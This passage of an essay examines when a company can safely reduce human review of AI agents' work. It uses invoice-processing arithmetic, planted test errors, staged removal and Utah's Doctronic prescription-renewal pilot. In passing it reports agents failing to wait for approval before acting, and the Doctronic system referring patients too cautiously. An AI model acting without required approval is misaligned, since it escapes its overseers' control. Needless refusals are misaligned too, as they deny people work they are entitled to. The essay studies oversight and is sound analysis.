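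The firm also has to know how many errors its clerks miss. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries. If the firm alters 100 invoices and the clerks catch 70, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because clerks will catch obvious mistakes more often. The payment system has to block the altered invoices, or the firm will pay the ones its clerks miss.

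### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent gets a share p of invoices wrong, the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. At the firm's break-even rate of 0.95%, the chance of 315 correct invoices in a row is about 5%. A firm that sees 315 without an error can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.95%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n cases without an error is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

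Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The invoice firm's clerks catch only 70% of errors, so the firm needs 450 invoices (315/0.7) without a correction.

The number rises in proportion to the cost of an error:

| Average cost of a missed error | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed if reviewers catch every error | Clean cases needed if they catch 70% |
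|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.95% | 315 | 450 |
| $3,000 | 0.095% | 3,150 | 4,500 |
| $30,000 | 0.0095% | 31,500 | 45,000 |

A company can also choose a different confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for the number of cases it would then need. If reviewers caught every error, the company would need about 480 cases without an error to be 99% confident that the error rate is below 0.95%, and about 170 to be 80% confident. The lower confidence level may be reasonable for errors that the company can easily reverse.

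Demanding a perfect record will reject many good agents. An agent that gets 0.2% of invoices wrong is well below the break-even error rate, but it has just a 53% chance of getting through 450 invoices without a correction. A larger test that allows some corrections is fairer. If the firm checks 2,000 invoices and accepts up to seven corrections, it can still be 95% confident that an agent that passes is below break-even, and the agent with the 0.2% error rate will pass 99% of the time.

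The firm must choose the test size in advance. If it restarts the count after each correction and stops at the first clean run of 450, even an agent with a 2% error rate will eventually pass by luck. At 10,000 invoices a month, that would take about four months on average.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If all 450 invoices come from ten suppliers, the firm has mostly learned whether the agent can read ten layouts. They also assume that the test cases represent future ones. A test in a quiet week may include few new suppliers and no end-of-year corrections. Once fraudsters learn that nobody checks invoices under $500, they can start sending invoices for $490.

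Finally, the agent has to stay the same after testing. A newer model can do worse at a particular company's work, and giving the agent access to another program can also change its behavior. Test results from before any such change apply only to the old version.

### Removing review by type of invoice

An average error rate can hide large differences between types of work. Suppose 9,000 of the firm's 10,000 monthly invoices match both the order and the delivery note, and the other 1,000 don't. The agent makes 200 errors a month, nearly all in the second group.

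| | Matching invoices | Invoices that don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Number a month | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent's errors | 18 | 182 |
| Cost of review | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Losses that review prevents | $3,780 | $38,220 |
| Monthly value of review, after its cost | −$14,220 | $36,220 |

Reviewing only the invoices that don't match is worth $36,220 a month, compared with $22,000 for reviewing every invoice and zero for reviewing none. A fixed rule should sort the invoices, because an agent that misreads an invoice may also classify it as a match with high confidence.

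Some reviews should probably be permanent. Suppose the firm gets 50 requests a month to change suppliers' bank details, and wrongly accepting one costs $30,000. The firm would need more than 52 years to collect even 31,500 clean cases. Reviewing all 50 requests at $2 each costs only $100 a month, so the firm has little reason to stop.

For the matching invoices, the firm can remove review in stages. At first, clerks approve each payment. After the agent passes the test, it can schedule payments itself, but the payment system holds them for a day while clerks check them. If that goes well, clerks can check a random sample of 500 a month. The payment system should also enforce a limit on each payment and on the day's total, since agents sometimes fail to follow instructions to wait for approval.

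The firm should decide in advance when to restore full review, for example in any month when the clerks correct four or more of the 500 sampled invoices. An agent that still gets 0.2% of invoices wrong would reach that threshold in fewer than 1% of months, while one whose error rate had risen to 2% would reach it in about 92%. But the firm can restore review only if it still has enough clerks, so it shouldn't cut their jobs as soon as the agent passes.

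### A staged removal in Utah

Utah is testing the staged removal of physician review for prescription renewals. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes three phases. Physicians first approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, then review renewals soon after the system issues them, and finally check a random sample. Doctronic has to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase.

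*Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that physicians will review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, but according to Fortune (2026), the 250 applies to each category of medicine. The difference matters because a system can be reliable with blood pressure drugs and unreliable with antidepressants. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%.

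Physicians didn't always agree with the system's early recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic's figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it, so in 3% neither did. Many of these disagreements may have been harmless. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the disagreements from roughly the first three months as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk" in its own analyses, and the office had heard of no serious safety incidents.

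The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a patient's last blood test showed that a drug was unsafe for them, both the AI and the reviewer could miss it, and the record would show that they agreed. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice has the same problem.

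When the system declined to renew a prescription and referred the patient to a clinician, the physicians thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the changed system would need a new test, because the additional approvals would be for renewals it previously referred to clinicians.

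Utah has at least kept its checks while it collects evidence, and seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal, Fierce Healthcare reports. By the end of September, the system had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and both reviewing physicians had disagreed with it over safety in 13 renewals, according to Nonalgorithmic. The state's medical licensing board asked in April for the pilot to be suspended, having learned of it only after it began. The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review Doctronic's figures. The pilot shows that a regulator can require review to be removed in stages, but it hasn't yet shown that the later stages are safe.

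### Keeping the remaining reviewers alert

The invoice firm still needs people to check the invoices that don't match, and these checkers can become careless. Mitchell and colleagues list measures that software developers and employers could use to prevent this.

Some of them change what the reviewer sees. In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. A clerk who saw all the changes at once might have noticed that the banking agents described earlier had charged a merchant's fees twice. Automated checks can also handle questions that need no judgment, such as whether the totals add up, so clerks have less to read.

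Other measures change the job. Clerks can take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly process invoices without the agent to keep their skills. The employer can stop rewarding them for speed and make sure that the people who check the agent's work don't benefit from approving it. At the invoice firm, this would rule out the project team that recommended buying the agent.

An employer can also measure how carefully people review. If clerks approve invoices faster over time but never reject more, they may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge individual performance. The measurement may also stop working once clerks know about it, since they can leave an invoice open for two minutes without looking at it. Catching a planted error is harder to fake, and the firm can give a clerk who misses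 one a break or a different task instead of a reprimand.

Most of these ideas come from earlier research on automation and human attention. The two new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested the full set on people supervising agents. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which gives vendors a reason to leave such features out.

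### Certificates and risk scores

A buyer might prefer to rely on someone else's test. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A developer would give a working copy of the agent to a third party, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The third party would run private tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed.

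The certificate would help answer Palmer's question about who approves the agent's actions. The invoice firm could use a level 4 certificate to confirm that the agent stops for approval, but not to learn how often the agent is wrong or whether the clerks read what they approve. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user can let it proceed with a simple approval.

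Feng and colleagues also sketch an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, the testers repeat the tasks, allowing a little more human help each time until it passes. The level depends on how much help the agent needed, so the choice of pass mark matters. With a pass mark of 90%, an agent could qualify for level 5 while failing one task in ten. They present both the certificates and the evaluation as early ideas and report no trial of either.

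*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides a scoring tool, designed for agents built in-house, that companies can already use. The tool rates an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve features, such as how far harm could spread and whether people can undo the agent's actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, where the recommended controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring. This rule is sensible for the invoice agent, because its harmless features don't make its access to the bank account safer.

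However, the examples show how much the result depends on who does the scoring. The scoring tool gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", but the example of an agent that makes purchases and payments scores 1 on that feature and lands in the middle tier. Another example only gives advice but lands in the top tier because it handles regulated data. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective. They don't test whether agents in the higher tiers cause more harm. A company can therefore use the tiers to decide what to examine first, but not to decide when to stop checking.

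### Can a company afford to test?

Mitchell and colleagues write that comprehensive testing of agents is too expensive for most companies that use them. That is probably true of testing everything an agent might do, but the invoice firm only has to test whether it can stop checking one type of invoice. It already pays clerks to review these invoices, so the main extra costs are better records, planted errors and some second opinions.

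Checking 2,000 matching invoices after a model update costs $4,000 in clerks' time, so monthly updates would use up a large part of the $14,220 saving. The firm could ask the vendor to keep the same version for six months. It could also run each new version on old invoices first and reject it without a live test if it does badly.

Testing may not be worthwhile for a small company, which can keep checking its invoices instead. With 100 invoices a month, it would need four and a half months to collect 450, and its reviews cost only $200 a month.

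A company can use the agent throughout the test, so testing delays only the saving on review. A rival that stops reviewing the same agent's work altogether loses more to errors than it saves. If the losses from errors fall on customers or the public, companies have more reason to worry that rivals will drop their checks sooner, because a company may then gain by skipping the test. In such cases, a regulator has a good reason to require the test, as Utah did.

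### When a certificate becomes a label

Vendors could turn autonomy certificates into another form of agent-washing. "Certified Level 5" sounds like the highest grade for quality, but it would mean only that the agent may act without approval. Companies that charge for certificates would also have a reason to be lenient, because a developer they refuse could go to another issuer.

Feng and colleagues compare their proposed autonomy certificate to the security certificates that websites use. Those are useful for securing a connection, but a fraudulent shop can have one too. An autonomy certificate would be harder to misuse if it had to show the agent's version, the tools it had during the test, the tasks it attempted and its error rate on each. The invoice firm could then see whether the test included short deliveries, but it would still have to try the agent on its own suppliers' invoices.
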